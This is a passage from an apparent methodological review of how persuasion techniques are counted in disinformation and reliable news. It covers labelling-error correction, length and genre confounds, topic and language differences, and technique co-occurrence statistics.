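Prevalence rises with length even when the writing style stays the same. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing a fear appeal, independently of the others, a post of 10 sentences has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and an article of 50 sentences has a 64% chance. Modzelewski and colleagues cite the greater prevalence of persuasion in longer texts to explain why their detection method helped more with articles than with social media posts.

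False alarms accumulate in the same way. An annotator with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each sentence would wrongly label 10% of the posts that contain no fear appeal, but 39% of the articles that contain none. If the texts in one corpus are longer than those in the other, the error rates will therefore differ, even if the annotator is equally careful with every sentence.

Prevalence tends to be higher in longer texts. To correct for this, researchers can compare texts of similar length, cut all texts to the same number of sentences, or count techniques per 1,000 words. However, the count per 1,000 words still includes false labels.

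### Hiding the source

An easy precaution is to remove outlet names and bylines, mix the two corpora and present the articles in random order. Modzelewski and colleagues took a more limited precaution with their dataset of nearly 2,000 articles from 44 sources. They rated each source as reliable, unreliable or mixed, but hid these ratings from the annotators who judged the articles' credibility. Removing the outlet's name as well gives stronger protection, because an experienced fact-checker may already have an opinion of a well-known site.

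Hiding the source cannot by itself make error rates equal across the groups being compared. The writing style may still reveal the outlet, and a language model may have seen the article in training. Annotators can still guess that a claim is false, and the texts still contain quotations and differ in length. Researchers also need to measure the error rates in each group.

### Measuring the errors in each corpus

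Researchers measure labelling error rates by drawing a random sample from each corpus, asking trained annotators to label it by hand, and comparing those labels with the ones used for the full count. Precision and recall from an earlier test are not enough, because the false-alarm rate they imply depends on how common the technique was in that test. Jose and colleagues' detector averaged 0.82 precision and 0.81 recall. With those scores, the false-alarm rate would be 18% if half the test sentences contained the technique, but 2% if only a tenth did.

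A sample of difficult cases also gives the wrong rates. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on a sample weighted towards hard cases and 0.916 on the balanced sample.

The correction can be large. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to label the purpose of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. Correction lowered the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and the share of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. But the corrected educational share would have been 12.7% with one annotator's labels as the reference and 24.0% with the other's. Annotators of persuasion techniques often disagree, so the corrected frequency of a technique can depend just as heavily on whose labels the researchers treat as correct.

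Corrected frequencies are very uncertain when the error rates are estimated from small samples. In the example with equal errors, the observed 26% for news corrects to 20% if the false-alarm rate is 0.15, but to 27% if that rate is estimated as 0.10 and to 12% if it is estimated as 0.20. Estimating the rate to within 5 points takes about 200 hand-labelled articles that do not contain the technique, or roughly 250 news articles in all. Crayton had far fewer for each prompt. In one comparison, the correction reduced an 11.3-point difference to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

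For rare categories, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends basing the sample size on the number of negative cases, because a small error in the false-alarm rate can exceed the true prevalence. The correction fails when a detector finds nothing, because no formula can recover the true prevalence from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automatic check known to miss most problems raised no flags.

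### Combining model labels with a hand-labelled sample

Newer methods correct the final statistic without estimating the two error rates separately. Suppose a model marks fear appeals in 42% of 10,000 disinformation articles. Researchers hand-label a random 500 of them and find fear appeals in 30%, while the model had marked 42% of the same 500. They subtract the 12-point difference from the model's 42% for all 10,000 articles and get 30%. They correct the figure for news in the same way, using a separate hand-labelled sample.

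Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both build on this idea. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the design-based method, which requires every text to have a known, nonzero probability of being selected for hand labelling. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that, under this condition, the methods need no assumptions about the model's errors, so they still work when a model is biased against one corpus. Free software is available, including an R package described in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026).

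The 500 hand labels alone would have given an estimate of 30%, so the model's labels are useful only if they make that estimate more precise. With the error rates in the unequal example, using the model to label an unlimited number of disinformation articles would improve precision only as much as hand-labelling about 80 more. For news, where the model produces fewer false positives, the improvement would equal that from hand-labelling about 300 more articles.

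Tests with real texts also favour human labels. When Baumann and colleagues used model labels without correction, they found a difference in 30% to 38% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. Corrections could bring this rate close to the 5% that a standard significance test allows, but they increased the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that included model labels.

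All these methods treat the hand labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, used simulations to test what happens when they are not. In a scenario meant to be realistic, the majority label of two coders gave almost exactly the right overall prevalence on average, because the coders' mistakes roughly cancelled out. But when the researchers used such labels to correct a comparison across texts, the mistakes made them underestimate the relationship so badly that none of their 95% intervals contained the true value.

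Chew and Williams restored the intervals to about 95% coverage by having an expert settle the labels for part of the hand-labelled sample. They suggest hand-labelling 10% to 20% of the texts and sending 10% to 25% of those to the expert. For a corpus of 10,000 articles, that means 1,000 to 2,000 hand-labelled articles and 100 to 500 expert decisions. The expert should see mostly articles the coders disagreed on, but also some they agreed on, to catch shared mistakes. The expert should not know the source either, since any bias in the expert's decisions directly biases the corrected figures.

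## Technique frequencies in disinformation and in reliable news

Most studies that compare disinformation with reliable news find more persuasion techniques in the disinformation. But the techniques are also common in reliable news, and they seem to be a more dependable sign of opinionated and partisan writing than of falsehood. None of the studies corrected its figures for labelling errors in each corpus, so mistakes by the annotators or models could account for part of any gap.

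### The six technique groups in five datasets

Modzelewski and colleagues used five language models to look for the six technique groups in English articles and social media posts. They drew roughly 400 to 500 texts from each of five datasets, which differ in how texts were judged credible.

| Dataset | Texts | Share that is disinformation | Basis of the credibility label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | COVID-19 news and posts | 21% | Labels supplied with the dataset |
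| ECTF | COVID-19 tweets | 41% | Labels supplied with the dataset |
| ISOT Fake News | News articles | 55% | Reputable or unreliable source, identified through the fact-checking site PolitiFact |
| MultiDis | Articles on eight disputed topics | 26% | Trained annotators judged each article |
| EUDisinfo | Articles on pro-Kremlin disinformation cases | 33% | Verdicts of EUvsDisinfo, an EU initiative |

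On average across the five models, at least one technique group appeared in 92% of the disinformation texts and 72% of the credible ones. The paper's appendix gives a Matthews correlation for each group. It is 1 if the group appears in every disinformation text and no credible one, 0 if the group is equally common in both, and negative if it is more common in credible texts.

| Technique group | Correlation with disinformation, mean of five models | Lowest and highest model |
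|---|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| Attack on reputation | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.55 |
| Simplification | 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.61 |
| Distraction | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Call | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.12 |
| Justification | −0.07 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
| At least one group | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.33 |

Four groups of techniques were more common in disinformation than in credible texts, whichever model labelled the texts. Calls and justification were about equally common in both, though justification was slightly more common in credible texts with Gemini 1.5 Flash's labels and in disinformation with Llama 3.3 70B's.

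Modzelewski and colleagues explain the two exceptions by noting that honest writers also use many of the techniques in these groups. For example, journalists cite experts to support a claim, which counts as an appeal to authority. A slogan such as "Make America Great Again!" is persuasive but not misleading in itself.

Such honest uses help explain why the figure for credible texts is as high as 72%. A model can also raise a false alarm for any of the six groups in each text. As a result, the "at least one group" measure is more weakly linked to disinformation than manipulative wording, attack on reputation or simplification individually.

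In *ExTax*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four newer models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, label texts from the same five datasets. They again found attack on reputation, simplification and manipulative wording more strongly associated with disinformation. Justification tended to occur in texts without emotional manipulation, a combination they regard as typical of real news. They do not list distraction, which had the weakest of the four positive correlations in the earlier study, among the distinctive groups.

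The pattern is therefore not specific to five models from 2024. But Luo and colleagues used the same datasets and credibility labels, so any bias in how the datasets' creators chose or judged the texts would affect both studies.

### What finding a technique is worth as evidence

Suppose that 10% of the texts a person reads are disinformation, and that the figures of 92% and 72% hold for them.

| Per 1,000 texts | Disinformation | Credible | Probability of disinformation |
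|---|---|---|---|
| At least one technique group found | 92 | 648 | 12.4% |
| None found | 8 | 252 | 3.1% |
| All texts | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The models find techniques only 1.28 times as often in disinformation as in credible texts (0.92 / 0.72). If 10% of texts are disinformation, finding a technique in a text raises the probability that it is disinformation to only about 12%. A reader who distrusted every text with a technique would distrust seven credible texts for each piece of disinformation.

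Finding no technique is stronger evidence than finding one, because credible texts are 3.5 times as likely as disinformation to contain none (0.28 / 0.08). It lowers the probability of disinformation to about 3%. But only 260 of the 1,000 texts contain no technique, and eight of those are disinformation, perhaps because they state something false in plain words.

The result also depends on how common disinformation is. In the five test sets combined, 35% of the texts were disinformation, and the same finding would raise the probability that a text is disinformation to 41%. Test sets like these overstate how useful a technique is as a warning in ordinary news, where disinformation is usually rarer.

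Single technique groups can be better evidence. A correlation alone doesn't determine how common a technique is in each kind of text, but if the models found manipulative wording in half of all the texts, a correlation of 0.57 would mean that about 89% of disinformation and 29% of credible texts contained it. Finding such wording in a text would then raise the probability that the text is disinformation from 10%, for example, to about 25%, so about three in four texts with manipulative wording would still be credible.

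### Technique density in conspiracy, propaganda and partisan texts

*Exploring the Usability of Persuasion Techniques for Downstream Misinformation-related Classification Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Piskorski and Stefanovitch, 2024) tested how well technique counts alone separate several kinds of misleading text from other articles. A classifier trained on the European multilingual news dataset marked the 23 techniques in each sentence. It was not very accurate, with a micro-F1 of 0.38 on English news.

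Their simplest measure was technique density, the number of techniques per sentence. For each collection of articles, the researchers plotted the distribution of density among the misleading texts and among the rest, then calculated how much the two distributions differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

If both kinds of text are equally common, the best possible guess from density alone is right in (1 + score) / 2 of cases. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 75% correct guesses, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

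In many of the collections, misleading articles also differed in length from the others. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore calculated the same score for the number of sentences, to see whether the techniques told the two groups apart better than length did.

| Texts compared | Collection | Score for technique density | Score for number of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories and other COVID-19 articles | COVID-DISINFO | 0.50 | 0.37 |
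| Conspiracy theories and other articles | LOCO | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Propaganda and other news | QProp | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Hyperpartisan and other news, labelled by article | HND | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Hyperpartisan and other news, labelled by source | HND | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Fake and real COVID-19 news in German | FANG-COVID | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Fake and real news in English | Kaggle | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Fake and real news in Spanish | Spanish FNC | 0.31 | 0.27 |
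| Unreliable and other news in English | FakeNewsCorpus | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Density was clearly more informative than length for conspiracy theories, propaganda and the larger of the two collections of hyperpartisan news (news with an extreme political slant). For fake news the results were mixed. Density separated the German COVID-19 articles well, but it was little better than length in the Kaggle and Spanish collections and much worse in FakeNewsCorpus.

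Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that persuasion techniques may not play a key role in whether a text is factual, and are more useful for finding passages worth checking. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that the European list has no labels for faked or distorted evidence.

FakeNewsCorpus is a weaker counterexample than its score suggests, because the researchers grouped satire and political articles with reliable news when they reduced its many labels to two classes. Satire and political articles are likely to contain a lot of ridicule and loaded language, which would narrow the gap between the classes.

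Emotive words account for only part of the differences. When the researchers left out loaded language and name-calling, the density score fell only slightly for QProp (from 0.45 to 0.42) and LOCO (from 0.42 to 0.39). It fell more in the Kaggle collection, from 0.36 to 0.25, which is below the score for length.

### Human labels with the outlet hidden

Two smaller studies used human annotators who could not see where an article came from. In the French experiment in *Exposing propaganda*, six annotators, including the study's designers, read 48 articles from five propaganda sites and 47 from five national news outlets, such as *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro*. The rating company NewsGuard and the French state body Viginum, which monitors foreign interference, had identified the propaganda sites, all of which appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

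The researchers removed the web addresses and mixed the articles at random. The annotators marked each whole article yes or no on 11 labels. Some labels resemble European techniques, such as "exaggeration" and "pejorative", which overlaps with name-calling. Others concern quality, such as "adequate sources" and "false information".

Ten of the 11 labels differed significantly between the two groups of articles, all except "satirical", which the annotators hardly used. They rarely found exaggeration, pejorative aims or dishonest titles in the national press, and labelled none of its articles fake news. The annotators could recognise some articles because five mentioned their own source and 11 broke off at a paywall, but the main contrasts remained when the researchers excluded all 16.

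According to *Propaganda Forensics*, 35% of the propaganda articles had adequate sources, compared with 80% of the mainstream ones. By the same calculation as before, finding poor sourcing, which is not a persuasion technique on the European list, would raise a 10% probability that an article is propaganda to about 27%. This is a far larger increase than finding at least one technique group gives for disinformation.

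Linders, Aben and van Mulken (2025), in *This is how to recognize conspiracy theory–based alternative news media*, compared 60 Dutch articles from October and November 2023. Half came from three well-known conspiracy-based sites, and half from the country's three largest and most trusted free news sites. All three researchers coded every article with the site names masked, and they counted a feature as present if at least two of them marked it.

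| Feature | Conspiracy-based sites | Mainstream sites |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration in the headline | 14 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Extreme content in the headline, such as a call for deaths | 13 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Suspense in the headline | 15 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| A number in the headline | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Evaluation or opinion in the last paragraph | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| First quotation presented as true or untrue | 6 of 30 | 0 of 25 |

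These differences are much larger than the one between 92% and 72%, but they probably exaggerate the usual difference. Linders and colleagues deliberately chose sites whose status was obvious, so their sample contains no partisan magazines or sensational tabloids, which would be harder to classify. The sample also has only 30 mainstream articles, so a technique found in none of them could plausibly appear in up to about 10% of mainstream articles.

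The small number of sites is also a limit. There are 20 ways to label three of six sites conspiracy-based and the other three mainstream, so if site is the unit of comparison, even a perfect split between the two groups has a two-sided p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 60 articles are good evidence about these six sites, but less so about conspiracy-based media in general.

### Which rival explanations the studies control for

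Disinformation and reliable news may use persuasion techniques at different rates for reasons unrelated to truth. The misleading articles could be longer, cover topics that provoke more anger, contain more opinion, or come from a few outlets with a sensational house style.

| Study | Length | Topic | Genre | Basis of the credibility label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modzelewski and colleagues; Luo and colleagues | No | No | No | Varies by dataset |
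| Nikolaidis and colleagues | Yes, with counts per sentence | Yes, in the two COVID-19 collections | No | Varies by dataset |
| *Exposing propaganda* | Partly, 1,000 to 10,000 characters | Partly, every article mentions Russia or Ukraine | No | Source |
| Linders and colleagues | Largely, with headlines and set passages | No | No | Source |

Article length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Nikolaidis and colleagues found large differences in technique density, which adjusts for length, and scores were similar whether they counted per character or per sentence. They also measured how many different techniques an article contains, which gave the highest scores for QProp and for the individually labelled hyperpartisan articles. Their formula for this measure doesn't adjust for length, although they say it does, so density is the safer measure.

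In the data of Modzelewski and colleagues, text length may have hidden part of the gap between disinformation and credible texts. Disinformation makes up 41% of the posts and 33% of the articles, and short posts have less room for techniques. Pooling posts with articles would therefore lower the figure for disinformation slightly more than the figure for credible texts. These shares don't show whether false articles were longer than true ones.

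**Topic** explains little when defined broadly. All the articles in COVID-DISINFO and FANG-COVID concern the pandemic, and these two collections had the highest density scores. Articles on the same broad topic can still differ in subject. A report on vaccination appointments and an article on supposed vaccine deaths are both about COVID-19, but appeals to fear have an obvious use only in the second. In the French experiment, 27 of the 48 mainstream articles originally selected dealt directly with the fighting in Ukraine, compared with 20 of the 48 propaganda articles.

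**Labels assigned by source** mark every article from an unreliable site as disinformation, including accurate sports reports. The technique counts may then reflect the site's house style, whether or not an article is false. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe FakeNewsCorpus as the only one of their collections labelled solely by source. According to Jose and colleagues, however, QProp's creators also labelled all its articles this way, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the outlets.

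Labelling articles by source can also narrow a gap, because partisan outlets publish some neutral articles. For hyperpartisan news, the density score was 0.42 when annotators had judged each article and 0.28 when the label came from the source. The comparison is rough. The collection labelled by article has only 1,273 texts, few enough for chance to produce a score of up to about 0.1, and its two classes differed more in length than those in the collection labelled by source.

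Judging each article separately can itself create a link between persuasion techniques and the disinformation label. Under the MultiDis guidelines, annotators had to treat any false or manipulative information as disinformation and rely mainly on debunking, defined as exposing falsehood or manipulation with the help of, among other things, classifications of techniques. An annotator could therefore label an article as disinformation partly because it contained persuasion techniques. When a model later finds techniques in the same article, some of the agreement follows from how disinformation was defined. A cleaner test would have one group check only the facts and another label only the techniques.

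**Genre** is the most serious gap in the controls, because propaganda sites publish a larger share of opinion than the mainstream press. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) sorted articles from the mainstream press and from the propaganda corpus used in the French experiment into reporting, opinion and satire-like writing. According to *Propaganda Forensics*, 78% of the propaganda articles were opinion and 3% were reporting, compared with 55% and 38% of the mainstream articles.

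Those shares could produce a large gap by themselves. Suppose that propagandists and journalists both use a technique in 80% of their opinion and satire-like articles and in 30% of their reports. The technique would then appear in 78.5% of the propaganda articles and 61% of the mainstream ones. This gap of 17.5 percentage points is nearly as large as the 20 points that Modzelewski and colleagues found in a different set of texts.

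*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* found more of the European techniques in the propaganda articles and linked this to genre, since over 90% of those articles are opinion or satire. Whether to adjust for genre depends on the research question. Propaganda sites often present opinion as news, so a study of what their readers encounter should include the effect of genre. A study of whether false articles are more manipulative than true ones should compare articles of the same genre.

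**Partisan writing** causes the same difficulty within opinion pieces. A columnist can attack an opponent's reputation, simplify a dispute and use loaded language without stating anything false. Technique density separated hyperpartisan news from other news about as well as it separated conspiracy theories from other articles in LOCO (a score of 0.42 in both cases). If a disinformation dataset contains more partisan articles than the reliable news it is compared with, it will contain more techniques even if false and true partisan articles are equally manipulative.

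For example, Luo and colleagues analyse an article that its dataset labels as disinformation, with a headline about Donald Trump getting "CRUSHED" over a New Year's Eve tweet. They trace the disinformation signal to the article's attacks, anger and one-sidedness, and do not identify a false claim in it. An equally scornful column in a respected newspaper would probably receive many of the same technique labels.

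None of these studies compared true and false opinion articles on the same subject with similar length and political slant, so they cannot separate the effect of falsehood from that of partisanship. Their results are better evidence that persuasion techniques are common in the kinds of articles found on unreliable sites than that writers use more of them when their claims are false.

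## How techniques vary by topic and language and which appear together

Some persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and casting doubt, are common in misleading content on almost every subject. How often others appear depends heavily on the subject. For example, fact-checked health claims appeal to fear about twice as often as fact-checked claims in general. These findings come mostly from comparing misleading texts with one another, not with reliable news.

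### Disinformation on four topics

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation*, used a classifier to detect 16 techniques in disinformation about Islam, COVID-19, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Doubt and loaded language were common in nearly every topic. Appeal to authority stood out in climate disinformation (odds ratio 11.37), and appeal to hypocrisy stood out in disinformation about Ukraine (odds ratio 19.28).

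Each ratio divides the odds that a sentence on one topic contains the technique by the odds for sentences on the other three topics. A technique can be rare and still have a high ratio. In an invented example, a technique found in 24% of climate sentences and 2.7% of the others has an odds ratio of 11.4, while one found in only 1.9% of Ukraine sentences and 0.1% of the others has a ratio of 19.3. Appeal to hypocrisy was among the rarest techniques in the study.

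The climate results rest on only 254 sentences. If the classifier marked a technique in five of them, the observed frequency would be 2%, but the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 4.5%. Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. The classifier is from the same family as the one in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, which has a macro-F1 of only about 0.24. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce two or three of those five labels.

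The way the climate sentences were selected may matter more than their small number. They come from a collection described in *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020), which includes only single English sentences that readers can understand without much background and check against evidence. Of its 1,535 claims, 253 are classed as refuted by Wikipedia, almost exactly the number of sentences in the later study. A sentence that names its source easily meets these criteria. For instance, one claim reports what an article in *Science* supposedly showed about carbon dioxide and temperature. A charge of hypocrisy often makes sense only with the sentence before it, so the same criteria would tend to exclude it.

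The Ukraine texts come from the EUvsDisinfo database, whose articles spread key pro-Kremlin messages, according to *Narratives at Conflict* (2024). If those messages include accusations of Western double standards, the ratio of 19.28 reflects Kremlin messaging, and the ratio could be quite different for falsehoods about the war from other sources.

Leite and colleagues also used GPT-4o to translate the texts that were not in English. Chee, Rubini and colleagues (2026) hand-coded translated tweets for *Decoding Influence Narratives* and warn that translation can lose nuances, particularly in implicit techniques such as the false dilemma. The climate sentences were originally in English, while EUvsDisinfo covers articles in 15 languages, so any techniques lost or added in translation would distort the comparison between the topics.

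### Topics and languages in a hand-labelled corpus

Piskorski and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Slavic corpus, which human annotators labelled in the original languages. Loaded language was the most common technique overall. Appeals to values were more common in documents about abortion and demographics, and appeals to fear were more common in documents about hate speech.

These differences are hard to attribute to topic alone. All eight documents on hate speech and 14 of the 15 on abortion are Polish parliamentary debates, so the results for abortion largely reflect how the Polish parliament debates. Differences between languages are also hard to attribute to language alone, because the Bulgarian texts are also debates but the Russian ones are Telegram posts. The table gives each technique's share of the labels in the data that Piskorski and colleagues used to test a span classifier.

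| Technique | Bulgarian debates | Polish debates | Russian posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 11.8% | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| Casting doubt | 12.9% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Appeal to values | 1.8% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| Repetition | 4.0% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| Causal oversimplification | 3.1% | 1.1% | 11.0% |

Repetition is rare in the Russian posts, probably in part because they average 359 words, compared with more than 1,100 for the debates. It is more than twice as common in the Polish debates as in the Bulgarian ones. Genre cannot explain that difference, but annotation might, because a separate team annotated each language and repetition was among the techniques that annotators disputed most in the earlier European project.

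### How common the strategies are in fact-checked claims

Guo and colleagues give much broader figures, based on their corpus of more than 200,000 fact-checked claims. For each of their 13 groups of strategies, the table shows the share of claims that use at least one, in the whole corpus and in its three most common languages.

| Strategy group | All claims | English | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
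| Authority | 65.2% | 65.9% | 60.5% | 66.8% |
| Emotional appeal | 64.7% | 61.5% | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Manipulating information | 33.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 37.0% |
| Appeal to fear | 30.0% | 30.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% |
| Commitment and consistency | 26.6% | 32.0% | 14.2% | 27.1% |
| Social proof | 20.9% | 20.3% | 22.9% | 18.1% |
| Hiding information | 18.1% | 19.5% | 23.2% | 16.6% |
| Fabricating information | 12.4% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
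| Vivid imagery | 11.0% | 12.1% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Unity | 7.1% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Conspiracy theory | 5.5% | 5.7% | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Scarcity | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Liking | 5.3% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Guo and colleagues found that 33.6% of claims manipulate information and 12.4% fabricate it, and they take this as a sign that misinformation distorts information more often than it invents it. That reading depends on how they grouped the strategies. The manipulation group contains eight strategies and the fabrication group only two, so a claim has more ways to count as manipulation. They also placed false attribution, which appears in 23.7% of claims, under authority. False attribution means citing a reputable source for something false or misleading, and an invented quotation is a typical case. If it counted as fabrication, that group would cover between 24% and 36% of claims,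 and the gap could disappear.

Authority and emotional appeal are common in every topic, but other groups vary more. Health claims make up 17% of the corpus but 35% of the claims that appeal to fear and 34% of those with a conspiracy theory. Political claims make up 29% of the corpus but 53% of the claims in the liking group, which includes ridicule. Scarcity appears in 19.5% of science and technology claims and in 8% or less of the claims on every other topic. This may simply be because the scarcity group includes "appeal to novelty", a label that suits almost any supposed discovery.

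The authority figures also cast some doubt on the odds ratio of 11.37 for climate disinformation. Across the eight broad topics of the fact-checked claims, 54% to 70% of claims use authority, so the odds ratio between any two topics is at most about 2. The studies define authority differently, and climate is only part of the environmental topic in the fact-checked claims, but the much smaller variation suggests that the selection of self-contained climate sentences may partly explain the higher ratio.

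Strategies differ little between channels once topic, language and date are held constant. A claim with an emotional appeal was 3 percentage points more likely to come from social media than one without, where the average across claims was 30%. All 13 groups of strategies together explained less than 1% of the remaining variation in where claims came from.

### Differences between languages

Emotional appeals are much more common in the Arabic claims than in the English or Spanish ones, while appeals to fear and manipulated information are less common. GPT-4o could assign at most five labels per claim, which may explain part of this contrast. The average claim uses about three of the 13 groups in each of the three languages, so when one group becomes more common, others will usually become less common. In Arabic claims, the model may have used labels for emotion that it would have used for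 something else in English ones.

The differences are larger in some smaller languages. Appeals to fear appear in 51% of Slovenian claims and 45% of German ones. Conspiracy theories appear in 20% of Slovenian claims but only 1.2% of Hindi and Bengali ones.

The percentages for each language depend on which claims its fact-checking organisations choose to check, and these choices differ, so the percentages do not measure national preferences for particular techniques. For example, an organisation that mostly checks captions on viral photographs will collect more emotional appeals than one that mostly checks politicians' statistics. The percentages are also not adjusted for topic.

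Chee and colleagues found almost the opposite for Arabic in their hand-coded sample of 5,982 tweets about two attacks in France in October 2020. The Arabic tweets were more likely than those in English, Turkish, Indonesian and Urdu to belong to a cluster that used assertions and fallacies to instil fear. Both results could be right because the samples differ so much. Fact-checked claims in Arabic may rarely appeal to fear in general, even though Arabic tweets about these attacks often did.

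Chee and colleagues describe their result as a difference in susceptibility, but they coded only the most retweeted 5% of original tweets in each language. They did not compare these with less popular tweets, so they cannot rule out that the techniques were just as frequent in tweets that nobody shared.

### Measuring which strategies appear together

Two common techniques will often appear together by chance. Piskorski and colleagues count how many sentences contain each pair of techniques, and pairs that include loaded language will tend to have high counts just because loaded language is so common. Testing whether two techniques are associated requires an estimate of how often they would appear together if they were unrelated.

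Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, 320 appeal to fear and 50 contain a conspiracy theory. If the two were unrelated, 32% of the 50 conspiracy claims, or 16, would also appeal to fear. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the observed number with this expected one:

PMI = log₂ (observed / expected)

| Claims with both | Observed / expected | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | +1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | −1 |

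Each step of 1 on this scale therefore means twice or half as many joint appearances as expected.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) gives misleading results when annotators can assign only a limited number of labels per claim. Suppose every claim in a corpus uses authority, fear and emotion, but the annotator may label only two of them and picks the two at random. Each strategy is then labelled in two thirds of the claims. If the labels were independent, any given pair would appear in 2/3 × 2/3 = 44% of claims. It actually appears in 33%, because there are three possible pairs and each claim can have only one. PMI is log₂ (0.33 / 0.44) = −0.42, which suggests that the strategies appear together less often than expected by chance, although every claim uses all three.

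GPT-4o's five-label limit has the same effect. Across the 78 possible pairs of strategy groups, the average PMI was −0.40, which corresponds to about 24% fewer joint appearances than expected. Guo and colleagues therefore also compared the pairs with a maximum-entropy baseline, which they constructed as follows:

1. They kept the number of strategy groups in each claim as it was. A claim with three groups still has three in the baseline.
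2. They gave each group a weight and filled the places in every claim at random, with heavily weighted groups more likely to be drawn.
3. They adjusted the weights until each group's expected total matched its real total.
4. They calculated how often each pair would appear together under these conditions and compared that with the observed number.

The baseline has this name because it fixes only the number of groups per claim and the total for each group, and leaves everything else as random as possible. In the imaginary corpus, it would place two labels in each claim and expect each pair in 33% of claims, exactly the observed share, so the apparent avoidance would vanish. In the real corpus, the average moved from −0.40 to −0.10, which means that most of the apparent avoidance came from the competition for labels.

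The baseline does not correct for labels that GPT-4o systematically left out. If the model tended to omit "emotional appeal" as redundant after naming "appeal to fear", the two would still seem to appear together less often than expected. This could affect one of the study's broader findings, that strategies of the same theoretical type tend to replace one another. The average score was −0.24 for groups of the same type and −0.03 for groups of different types, but a model is also most likely to treat similar labels as duplicates.

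### The cluster of conspiracy, fear and fabrication

Authority and emotional appeal, the two most common groups, appear together about as often as expected by chance. The strongest cluster consists of conspiracy theory, appeal to fear, fabricating information, unity (appeals to a shared identity), and commitment and consistency. Fear and fabrication appear together about 42% more often than expected, and unity and fabrication about 52% more often. Conspiracy theories appear less often than expected with social proof, vivid imagery and manipulated information.

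The cluster is distinctive but not typical of fact-checked claims, since only 5.5% of them contain a conspiracy theory. The name "fabrication" is slightly misleading for its part of the cluster, because that group consists mostly of "unverified claims", or statements without supporting evidence. These appear in 11.3% of the corpus, while only 1.2% is labelled as outright fabrication.

Some of the links may follow from the definitions. The study defines a conspiracy theory as involving powerful forces with negative intent and often lacking sufficient evidence, so a claim that fits this description is also likely to be frightening and unsupported. But the definition cannot explain all of the links, because fear and fabrication still went together when Guo and colleagues removed every claim labelled as a conspiracy theory. The excess in the remaining 202,759 claims was about 39%.

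The cluster also appeared within individual languages. Guo and colleagues recalculated the baseline separately for each of the 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims, and conspiracy theory was positively linked to both fear and fabrication in all 15. The correlation between a language's 78 scores and those for the whole corpus had a median of 0.83 and was lowest for Tamil, at 0.63.

The figure of 0.83 somewhat overstates the similarity between languages, because each language is compared with a corpus that includes it. When Guo and colleagues compared the languages with one another, the median correlation was 0.70. For political claims alone, in nine languages, it was 0.50, although smaller samples make that figure noisier. Some of the similarity may therefore come from shared topics, such as COVID-19, and some from the way GPT-4o, which labelled all the languages, assigns labels.

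Other links varied by language. Unity and conspiracy theory appeared together in 99 Arabic claims, more than twice the expected 43, but in only 36 Spanish claims, compared with an expected 53. The pair appeared together less often than expected in the corpus as a whole, but more often than expected within health, environmental and religious claims.

The evidence for dividing all 13 groups into two sets, one around conspiracy theory and one around authority, is weaker than the evidence for the links within the conspiracy cluster. When Guo and colleagues moved the links to random positions, the best division of the randomized links scored nearly as well on average as the best division of the real ones (0.332 against 0.355, p = 0.20).

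### What the fact-checkers' choices leave out

Fact-checkers choose claims that seem important, checkable and possibly wrong, so their archives are not a random sample of what people read. The corpus also has no reliable-news baseline against which to compare a figure such as the 65% for authority. Fact-checkers rated only 4.3% of the claims true, or about 9,200. That is enough for a precise comparison, but these claims would rarely include routine news, such as a report of a council meeting, because someone had found each one doubtful or important enough to check.

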